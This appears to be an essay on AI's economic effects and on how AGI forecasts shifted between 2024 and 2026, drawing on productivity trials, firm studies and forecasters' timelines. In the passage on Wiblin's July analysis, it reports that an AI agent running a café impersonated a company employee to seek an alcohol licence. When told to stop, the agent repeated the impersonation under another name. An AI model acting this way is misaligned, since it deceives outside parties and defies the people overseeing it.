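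The Philippines, whose outsourcing industry Evans used to illustrate his open question about tasks and jobs, hasn't followed this pattern. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026) cites the industry association as saying that the industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Both reports can be right, because Philippine firms may be winning work from more expensive countries while the total shrinks, and the association also counts back-office work.

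Call-centre employment fell 5.3% in almost three years, or about 2% a year, after more than a decade of growth. Any prediction that chatbots would have emptied call centres by now was wrong. If employment kept falling at 2% a year, call centres would still have more than 80% of their peak workforce in 2033.

### What happens when programmers use AI

Software developers use AI more than almost anyone, so their output should be the first to show a large gain. In METR's trial of early 2025, sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

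METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, puts the overall speed-up at 6%, with a range of 5% to 25% depending on the developer and the task.

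The trial lost tasks as well as enthusiastic participants, so these estimates probably understate the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to keep people who found the rules annoying. Becker and colleagues think AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but they call their data very weak evidence of how much.

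METR has since tried a design that avoids this problem. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave everyone the same task, making a training script run faster, and randomly assigned each person one of two models. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from a better model alone. However, this was a pilot on one well-defined task, and it compared two models, so it doesn't measure the gain over having no AI.

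A company cares more about finished software than about hours saved on a task. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using records of code, projects and meetings. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long each firm's security and legal checks took, although the study wasn't a randomised trial.

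After firms adopted coding agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pieces of work for review, but the number of completed tasks and projects didn't rise significantly. The extra code seems to have been delayed in review, where another programmer checks it before release. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French account of the study, reports that review times rose by 49% and requests for changes nearly doubled.

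The study drew wide attention in October. Slashdot's headline, *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), overstates the result, because Chen and Stratton's estimates rule out only an increase in finished work of more than 12%. An increase of 8% would fit their data and would be a large gain for most industries. Chen and Stratton also found no significant effect on jobs. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment, but among engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

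Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that coding activity rose by as much as 180% among developers using AI tools, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. App downloads didn't rise to match. A 30% increase in releases is substantial, but people have limited time to try new apps, and some of the extra ones may not be worth trying.

As in Jones and Tonetti's work, the slowest tasks limit how much a researcher who spends half her time coding can get done. If AI made her coding ten times faster, she might get 1.8 times as much done. METR (2026) allows for her replacing some of her other work with more code, for example by testing an idea instead of discussing it, which might raise the figure to 2.3 times.

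A review bottleneck may not last, since AI can also check code, and Chen and Stratton's data end only a few months after coding agents became popular. If in 2028 firms are still writing far more code without finishing more software, the moderates' case will be much stronger, because programmers have fewer obstacles to using AI than almost anyone else.

### How long each side can wait

Moderates accept that AI may take many years to raise productivity noticeably. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about fourteen years after IBM launched its PC, and factories took even longer to benefit from electricity. If AI takes as long as the PC did, counting from the release of ChatGPT, a clear gain would appear around 2036. Measured productivity may dip before then, because staff spend hours redesigning their work, and the statistics count those hours but not the value of the improvements.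 Economists call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve.

The moderate view is consistent with fourteen years of ordinary economic figures, so four such years do little to support it. Unusually good figures could count against it much sooner. If output per hour grew by 4% a year from 2027 to 2029, with gains in shops and hospitals as well as technology companies, the moderate timetable would be wrong. One strong quarter during an investment boom is much weaker evidence.

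The present data are also consistent with the rapid view, because AI companies employ so few people that they could automate all their research with hardly any effect on GDP. Slow growth wouldn't make such AI safe. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may speed up its risks, because someone who uses AI to break one essential link, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage.

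But the rapid view also predicts that social change will follow quickly, and national figures can test that. If AI better than any expert arrives in 2028 and growth is still 2% or 3% in 2031, the economic half of the forecast will have failed, even if the technical half was right. Forecasters could keep postponing this test if the AI arrives late, so they should say now how many years after its arrival they expect growth to rise. Three years would be a generous limit, because the rapid view predicts quick change.

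## How commentators moved between the two views from 2024 to 2026

People who forecast AI progress have changed their minds much faster than the national statistics have changed. Between late 2024 and late 2026, opinion among them shifted towards a rapid transition, then away from it, then back. Hardly anyone switched completely from one view to the other. Most changed the date by which they expected AI to automate AI research or office work, usually by one to four years. Evans kept much the same view of the pace throughout.

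### Two years of swings

OpenAI's o1 and o3 set off the first swing toward the rapid-transition view in late 2024. They were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and they could suddenly do many things that earlier models could not. In January 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three, as Wiblin recalls. *AI 2027* brought these ideas to a far larger audience that April. Its writers thought progress would probably be slower than in their story, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four in five possible futures.

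Commentators shifted toward the moderate view in the second half of 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, was exactly on the existing trend for capabilities, but much of the public considered it a flop. Reasoning models had become very good at mathematics and code without becoming much better at tasks such as booking a flight. Companies were selling agents, but most people found them too unreliable to use. On Metaculus, the forecast for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 in about a year.

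Opinion moved back toward the rapid-transition view within weeks of the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, as programmers found that they could leave it to do sizeable projects on its own. By February, 80,000 Hours (2026) had added an update to its article on why forecasts had lengthened, because they had shortened again. In one example from the update, a Google engineer said Claude Code took an hour to produce a working prototype of something her team had spent a year considering how to build. Forecasts shortened further in November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

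Measured progress was much steadier than opinion. On Epoch AI's index, the best available model's score rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and GPT-5 was in line with the faster trend. This pace had not slowed when people lengthened their forecasts in late 2025, so they did so because they had come to doubt that it would last, or that the scores meant as much as they had hoped.

### Why Wiblin expected slower progress in January 2026

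Rob Wiblin recorded his explanation of the longer forecasts on 29 January 2026, and he shared many of the doubts he described. AI enthusiasts had hoped that training models on problems with checkable answers would also make them good at messier work, as training them to follow instructions had improved their performance on almost every task people gave them. The gains in reasoning didn't carry over in the same way. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his own forecast, because it ruled out one route to unexpectedly rapid progress.

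Wiblin also worried about cost. A reasoning model can improve by thinking better or by thinking for longer, and he reported that longer thinking accounted for more than two-thirds of the gains. It seemed that companies could make such a large increase only once. They could raise a model's thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to raise it to ten minutes or a hundred for ordinary questions. Some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a software engineer.

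More training on reasoning also seemed to require a lot of computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that it might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the older method, which trains a model to predict the next word of a text. A model may write hundreds of pages while attempting a hard problem, and the only feedback it gets is whether its final answer was right.

Wiblin said he would be "pretty shocked" if AI fully automated AI research in 2027. He could imagine it in 2028, given some surprising breakthroughs, and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. He also saw a very real chance that it would take much longer. But he wasn't confident in his argument, because AI companies had several times run out of one way to improve their models and had always found another.

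### What he had changed by July

When Wiblin recorded a second analysis on 3 July, he thought his January one might be "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". He now had five reasons to expect AGI sooner. Useful agents had arrived about a year before he would have guessed, AI revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected, and Anthropic was reporting that AI significantly sped up its research. Anthropic's Mythos model had also brought a jump in capabilities about three months ahead of schedule, and he had been wrong about the cost of AI reasoning.

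In January he had argued that AI was on its way to costing more than the people it might replace. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then analysed METR's tasks and found that a successful AI attempt still cost around 3% of what a person would, even as the tasks got longer. At that rate, AI would cost $3 for a one-hour task that a person does for $100, and $60 for a 20-hour task that a person does for $2,000. The longer task costs twenty times as much either way, so AI is no less economical. Models were writing hundreds or thousands of times as much as they had several years earlier, mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks.

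This part of the January case began to weaken within weeks. The February update reported a reply from Epoch AI, which pointed out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Ord's estimate of a millionth was also based on little data, from early reasoning models. Other researchers objected that efficiency was the wrong thing to measure. Older models almost never completed programming tasks that take people more than about ten minutes, however long the models thought, and training on reasoning had let newer models do tasks that take people hours.

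Wiblin no longer expects the cost of thinking to hold AI back much in the next few years, though he notes that Redwood's result is one analysis of one benchmark. If the 3% figure is right, a company could let a model think for roughly 30 times as long before it cost as much as a person. This would be a one-time improvement, and perhaps a small one, but a lab might pay for it to replace its most expensive researchers.

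METR's time horizons had kept doubling about every four months. Wiblin found this impressive, but it didn't change his forecast because he had expected the trend to continue. He was right not to shorten his timeline in response, since a forecast that already assumes a trend shouldn't get shorter each time the trend holds.

AI's poor performance on messy work still made Wiblin hesitant about the rapid-transition view. Andon Labs had put an AI agent in charge of a café in Stockholm, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance at the company's San Francisco shop fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. The café's agent also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, it tried again using a different employee's name. Wiblin thought models had improved at such work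 from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". Nobody could tell him whether models were improving faster or slower at messy work than at well-defined tasks, which he considered one of the most important open questions for forecasters.

His forecast became about one year shorter overall. He would now be shocked by fully automated AI research in 2026, could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. He had five reasons to shorten the forecast and only one not to, but the five overlap a great deal, so he was right not to count each as separate evidence. Better coding agents explain much of the revenue and much of the help Anthropic's researchers were getting.

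He also still saw a real chance that AGI would take until the mid-2030s. He argued that by 2030 the AI industry would be using so much of the world's chip output that it could no longer grow by taking chips from phones and games consoles. Progress could then slow if AI had not already started to improve itself.

The shorter forecast also changed Wiblin's view of policy. He had declined to sign a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. In July he said the benefits of slowing down would soon outweigh the drawbacks.

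### Which July judgements have gone out of date

Wiblin's assessment of AI's progress in mathematics lasted about two months. In May an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a flat plane can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin couldn't decide whether this should shorten his forecast. OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much computing power it had used on other problems without success, and he was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in a subject that suited it. He said the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected hadn't happened, "at least not yet".

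OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations came in September. That month, Patel (2026) discussed "the current explosion of maths progress" with his guest in *Noam Brown*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and Mowshowitz wrote afterwards that proofs kept coming quickly, including from Google.

The new proofs should change Wiblin's forecast only a little, because he had already decided to assume that AI would be superhuman at mathematics and to pay more attention to cafés and shops. He also said he would change his mind if a model had a sudden flash of insight that recast a whole problem, as human mathematicians occasionally do. A correct proof doesn't show whether the model reached it that way or by trying every method available to it. But a run of major results can't be luck, as the one surprising result in May could have been, so he would now have good reason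 to count mathematics as modest evidence that AGI will arrive sooner.

Later evidence has also weakened Wiblin's explanation of Mythos. The model represented about six months' progress in three months, but over the next two months Anthropic's progress seemed to return to its old rate, even though its staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin concluded that the jump probably came from training a much bigger model, though he warned that he had only two data points. METR later estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, which suggests a more lasting acceleration. But dprkay's version of METR's chart shows both a single jump and a faster trend after it, so Wiblin may have been partly right.

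Anthropic's revenue growth, by contrast, slowed sharply in the third quarter, so revenue is somewhat weaker evidence for a shorter forecast than it seemed in July.

### Karpathy, Patel and Christiano

Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and founding member of OpenAI, changed his view the fastest. Wiblin reports that in October 2025 Karpathy called AI agents slop and said they would take another decade to work. In December, after trying new coding agents, he wrote "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake.

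Karpathy's two statements cover different things, though 80,000 Hours calls them a complete reversal. The decade he predicted was for making agents work, and the earthquake he later described was in programming. Someone can consistently believe that agents have transformed programming and that an agent able to run an office is years away. He may also have been right about the agents he used in October, since Opus 4.5 came out before his second statement. He was wrong to expect such a long wait for agents useful to programmers, and he changed his mind after using better ones for work he knows extremely well.

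Dwarkesh Patel changed his view more slowly and gave more of his reasons. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), he said that spending more than 100 hours trying to get language models to help produce his show had lengthened his forecast. The models did simple editing tasks moderately well but never got better at them. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

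Patel's explanation for slow adoption was almost the opposite of Evans's. He thought large companies were slow to use AI because the models couldn't learn on the job and so couldn't do an employee's work, not because "management is too stodgy". He was willing to bet at even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

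In a reply, Daniel Kokotajlo more or less agreed about the taxes but expected AI to learn on the job by the end of 2028. He argued that once AI could do the coding, research would speed up, and an advance that seemed likely in 2032 would arrive much sooner.

By November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. His main objection is still that current models' inability to learn makes them less productive, but he now expects researchers to fix this sooner. He thinks automated AI research will lead to superintelligence, which is close to what Kokotajlo told him in 2025. Superintelligence would have to include learning on the job, so his date for that ability is at least two years earlier than before. Changing his forecast was easier for him than it would be for Evans, because his longer forecast never depended on how slowly companies make decisions.

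Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and previously led safety work at OpenAI and at a US government institute, had long been associated with slower forecasts. AI Futures Project cites his essay "Takeoff speeds" as an argument that the final stage of AI development would be gradual. In March 2026, in a passage Wiblin quotes, Christiano wrote that there could be "a relatively fast takeoff starting very soon". He said there were no longer strong quantitative signs that transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, was far off, and that timelines of one to four years were "consistent with existing trends".

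This wasn't a prediction that such AI would arrive within four years, since a date can be consistent with a trend and still be unlikely. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that in November Christiano saw a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he also thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. He had become more worried about the near future, but we can't tell by how much because his March statement contains no comparable probability.

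### The AI Futures Project's forecasts by milestone

The AI Futures Project publishes more forecast dates than anyone else, and people often confuse them. The table gives median forecasts by Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. It uses "automated coding" for both the superhuman coder milestone in the 2025 forecasts and the slightly less demanding Automated Coder milestone in later updates. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

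| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coding | April to June 2025 | Early 2028 | 2030 |
| Automated coding | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated coding | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated coding | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
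| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Most of the 2025 and January 2026 forecasts for AGI come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), written after newspapers misreported the group's new simulation. Several newspapers compared the earlier forecast's most likely year, 2027, with the new forecast's median, which made the delay look longer than it was. Some also mistook the simulation's default output, which used Lifland's assumptions, for Kokotajlo's forecast.

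The group also caused confusion in December 2025 when it announced that its new simulation predicted fully automated coding three to five years later than the old one. This was the change in the simulation's output under Lifland's assumptions, with which the old version could give a date as early as January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. Lifland had never believed the early date. He had forecast 2030 because he suspected the old simulation contained mistakes, so his own forecast moved by only about two years. Kokotajlo's moved by a little less. Kokotajlo's AGI forecast had already reached the end of 2029 by August 2025, and he added only one more year by January 2026.

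New evidence about AI caused only part of the five-year change in the simulation. The group attributes about two of those years to expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. Part of this corrected an error in the old version, which had in effect assumed that software improvements never get harder to find. Another two years came from slower growth in computing power and staff, and from recognising that experiments need chips as well as researchers. Updated estimates, mostly about time horizons, accounted for the remaining year.

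Kokotajlo said in December that the new simulation clashed with his intuition. He found it hard to believe that automated coding was more than five years away, but decided that his intuition was probably wrong. He said he would shorten his forecast if time horizons kept growing fast or if AI revenue rose at least fourfold in 2026.

Time horizons kept growing quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their forecasts for automated coding about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered the length of task an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% success, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The shorter doubling time follows from measurements, but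 the lower requirement is a personal judgement about a single model, and others can reasonably give it less weight.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had very different levels of confidence in their August medians. Kokotajlo gave automated coding a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070. In the same update, Lifland and colleagues made clear that their forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically possible. Earlier forecasts were vague about this, so the assumption may explain part of any difference between early and recent dates.

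In November the group switched to a later milestone, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, and still gave an earlier date. Lifland's forecast changed the most. In August he expected automated coding in January 2030 and automated research after that. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues all expected automated research in 2027, which made his forecast more than two years earlier, mainly because of METR's report.

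Kokotajlo's recent changes are small compared with his earlier ones. His median forecast for AGI was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, but by November 2020 he gave even odds of an irreversible turning point by 2030. From then until early 2026, his forecast stayed between 2027 and 2030, a range of about three years, even though headlines reported a delay.

### Who moved towards the moderate view?

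Clear examples of moves toward the moderate view in 2026 are hard to find. Kokotajlo's January date was slightly later than his November one, but by April he had moved it earlier than both. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster started with a median of early 2031 for fully automated AI research, then moved to slightly longer timelines after thinking more carefully, without any new evidence. That forecaster is still far from expecting AI to spread over decades. Wiblin counted AI's poor record at running businesses as a reason to expect AGI later, but his other evidence outweighed it.

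Researchers who had been sceptical of the boldest claims tended to move the other way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that prediction coming true at around 6%. In Redwood Research's later *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author admitted having underestimated how long a programming task models could manage when the results were easy and cheap to check. The estimate rose from about four times the length of the tasks in METR's tests to around 20 times, which led the author to expect faster progress during 2026. However, the same post put models' time horizon on ordinary tasks inside AI companies at a half or a third of METR's figure, so the evidence for a rapid transition came mainly from work that a computer can check.

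The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström described himself in November as "shortening my timelines again". In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), he says Christiano's interview pushed him further in the same direction. People influence each other's forecasts, so several people changing their forecasts in the same month is weaker evidence than if each had done so independently.

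In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that forecasts should be shorter but thinks people should have shortened theirs months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal progress. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. His criticism is fair when applied to people who ignored the companies altogether. But a company's statements about its own speed are weaker evidence than an outside assessment, so it was reasonable to shorten forecasts further after METR's report.

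### Forecasters with much later dates

Ege Erdil has shortened his timeline a lot but is still far from Kokotajlo. In 2025 he appeared on Patel's podcast in an episode called "AGI is still 30 years away". His median for full automation is now 2040, about 14 years away. The episode title is only a rough guide to his forecast at the time, and "AGI" and "full automation" may differ, but it is fairly clear that his forecast has moved earlier. He and Kokotajlo also made predictions for 2027, which are easier to check. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

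The Forecasting Research Institute found much later dates among a broader group. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Both medians assume that this happens this century, and could only be later without that assumption.

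Definitions don't explain the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project. Under the project's definition, AGI has to match top experts, which is if anything harder than beating 90th-percentile professionals, yet in April Kokotajlo expected it in about 2029 and Lifland in about 2033. The panel answered before METR's report and the autumn's mathematical proofs, so its members may have changed their views since. But coding agents had already taken off when the panel answered, and the AI Futures Project had much the same public evidence.

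A panel's median also depends on how the organisers word the question. The AI Futures Project notes that in a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the automation of all occupations was 2116. Machines that could do every task better could presumably do every job, so the 69-year difference suggests that many of the academics hadn't thought their answers through. Superforecasters have at least earned some trust on other questions, though mostly ones that resolve within a few years. The superforecasters' date of 2047 is a good reason to doubt that 2027 is as likely as the AI Futures Project believes, but it is weak evidence about which decade AGI will arrive in.

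## Why forecasts swing, and when a swing is justified

Forecasters should change their forecasts when they learn something new, so the swings of 2025 and 2026 weren't necessarily mistakes. But the Metaculus forecast for strong AGI moved later by 28 months in about a year, and by early 2026 many people were moving their forecasts earlier again. Swings that large are more suspicious, because either people learned a great deal in those months or something besides evidence influenced them.

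### What the Epoch Capabilities Index did meanwhile

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a useful check on the mood because it changes much more smoothly than the mood does. It combines results from 40 benchmarks, by Wiblin's count, into one scale for comparing models over time. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so the units have no meaning in themselves.

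Using data up to August 2026, Epoch AI found that the record score had risen in a nearly straight line since the first reasoning models of September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year before them. GPT-5, the supposed flop of August 2025, came within a tenth of a point of that line. This comparison is slightly circular, because GPT-5 and later models helped determine the line. But a line fitted only to the five reasoning models that had set earlier records would have predicted a score of about 150.5, and GPT-5 scored half a point less.

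The pessimism of that autumn was slightly better supported. The record barely rose until mid-November, when it was nearly four points below the line, or about three months behind. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made up most of the gap on 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro closed it on 11 December. Pessimists had other reasons at the time, such as the cost of long reasoning, but a brief three-month lag can't by itself justify moving a forecast by 28 months.

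The swing back is harder to explain from the index. Claude Opus 4.5, the model that convinced so many programmers, scored 149.97, which was no better than GPT-5 and more than four points below the line. Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, scored higher. Yet the programmers' later spending on coding agents shows they were right that something had changed. An average over dozens of tests may barely move when an agent becomes reliable enough to work unsupervised, and the index is steadier than opinion partly because it leaves out important changes like this.

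The trend may also not be a straight line. In its April report, Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves fitted the data about as well as a straight line did, but it found no acceleration on a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's trend line gave about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the expected range and about five months ahead of the trend. This fits METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, but Bogaart and colleagues rightly call it just one data point.

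### Attention moves between tests and use

Epoch AI also gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This result is compatible with the record, and someone who had been following both kinds of evidence would have expected something like both results. Someone who hadn't, and who read about the record and then the work tasks within a week, might change her mind twice.

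Dwarkesh Patel has said that models are becoming more impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as quickly as people with long timelines predict. If he is right, anyone who judges progress sometimes by demonstrations and sometimes by results in workplaces will keep moving between the rapid-transition and moderate views.

A survey offers a partial test. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025, as AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what happened.

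| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing bugs in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
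| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were enthusiasts, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were close on most benchmarks and overestimated public concern, as Patel's remark would suggest. But they underestimated revenue by almost half, so by that measure AI became useful faster than even they expected. The revenue figure they started from was a few months old, though Epoch AI thinks a current one would have raised their forecast only to about $19 billion.

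One forecaster who took part wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, and noted that this reversed the conventional wisdom. "Use" covers several things that grow at different speeds, so a person can find support for either camp by choosing which one to cite.

People who expected such machines by 2030 and people who expected them later did about equally well in the survey, so a forecaster shouldn't change sides because one side seems to have forecast the past year well. The two sides may agree about next year's benchmark scores. Epoch AI points out that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards machines that can do everything, and a correct forecast of a benchmark can't settle that.

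### Whether one release should change a worldview

Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. If an update to one product can change someone's view of where AI is going, they question how reliable that person's evidence was. They had earlier seen opinion shift on whether bigger models would keep improving, after almost no new information. They add that their own forecast of slow effects never depended on capabilities stalling. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is therefore a reason to change one's mind about that forecast.

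For Narayanan and Kapoor, GPT-5 is a good example of successful work on adoption. OpenAI had partly aimed to make the product easier to use, and GPT-5's automatic choice of model greatly increased the number of people who used reasoning models.

Other releases justify a change of mind because rival theories predicted different results. In late 2024 people were arguing about whether AI progress had hit a wall. While AI Digest's survey was still open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. A jump like that might have had a 5% chance if progress had stalled and a 25% chance if it was still fast. The announcement would then have been five times as likely under fast progress, and someone who had thought the two theories equally probable should have raised their probability of fast progress from 50% to 83%.

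For GPT-5, the same calculation supports only a very small change in forecast. The chance of a model landing exactly on trend might have been 60% if fast progress was continuing and 50% if it was about to slow. Someone who thought continued fast progress was 50% likely should have moved to about 55%, but much of the public moved towards expecting a slowdown.

One possible reason is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to what one already believed. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) presents a model in which a person can become less confident after seeing evidence that supports her view. Suppose she is 90% sure that progress is fast and sees weak supporting evidence, twice as likely if she is right. She should move to about 95%, but if she judges only by the new evidence, she ends up at 67%. In the model, such a person's beliefs also depend heavily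 on the latest evidence, which would produce swings like those in opinion about AI. The model is about people in general, so it shows only that the swings could have arisen this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is therefore right about GPT-5 and their own thesis, but too broad when applied to forecasts that depend on capability. They have only partly explained what evidence about capability would count against their position. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They say their claims about the remaining barriers will face a much harder test once agents reach that point.

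### When a date depends on a few numbers

Some forecasts move a long way because the forecaster multiplies a small change by a large number. If AI needs ten more doublings of its time horizon to automate coding, shortening the doubling time from five and a half months to four moves the date from 55 months away to 40. If the forecaster also decides that AI needs to handle tasks lasting one year instead of three, that removes about 1.6 doublings and leaves 34 months, 21 fewer than in the original forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo made these two changes in his April update.

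A change like this is justified to the extent that someone has measured the new number. But a forecaster who knows how uncertain the doubling time is should already have allowed for it. If she had given equal weight to doubling times of four and five and a half months, her central estimate would have been 47.5 months, and learning that the shorter time was right would have moved it by 7.5 months instead of 15. A large jump after one measurement often means that the earlier forecast was too confident.

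### Friends, incentives and self-image

Andy Masley, a writer in Washington, describes a more personal influence in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options* (2026). He admits that he is strongly drawn to beliefs about AI that suit the upbeat, hard-to-alarm person he wants to be. He compares choosing beliefs this way to filling a plate at a buffet, and thinks the same impulse would have made him play down both World Wars before they began.

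He has sometimes resisted it. As a teacher in early 2020, he told his classes to take their belongings home every day, about a week and a half before COVID closed the school. He also once went to work despite an anonymous shooting threat, because such threats are so often false that he judged the school safer than his drive there. He relied on the numbers both times, and they justified alarm only about COVID.

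Masley's evidence is his own introspection. Self-image is also a poor explanation for rapid swings, because someone who wants to seem calm in October usually still wants to in December. It better explains why some people never change their minds. Financial incentives have the same limitation. An AI company benefits every month from investors thinking AGI is close, so the incentive can bias its forecasts without making them swing.

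Talk among colleagues changes quickly. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 a series of Patel's interviews dominated discussion inside the industry. Patel's guests argued that AI couldn't do significant jobs until it became perhaps 100 times more reliable, could learn on the job, or improved in some other major way. Two months later the mood had reversed, although Wiblin could see no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor also met people in charge of AI strategy at businesses who had doubted their own sensible plans because of the hype, and who felt reassured after reading the essay.

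Learning from other people is often reasonable. A manager who can't program should take notice when programmers say that their tools have improved. But if fifty colleagues agree because they all listened to the same interview, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the interview itself.

### How a median can jump when belief barely moves

A forecaster might think AI will either automate its own research very soon or run into obstacles and take much longer. One reason to expect a gap between these outcomes is that, according to Wiblin, by about 2032 the AI industry will have few chips left to take from other industries, and a single model might cost $1 trillion or more to train.

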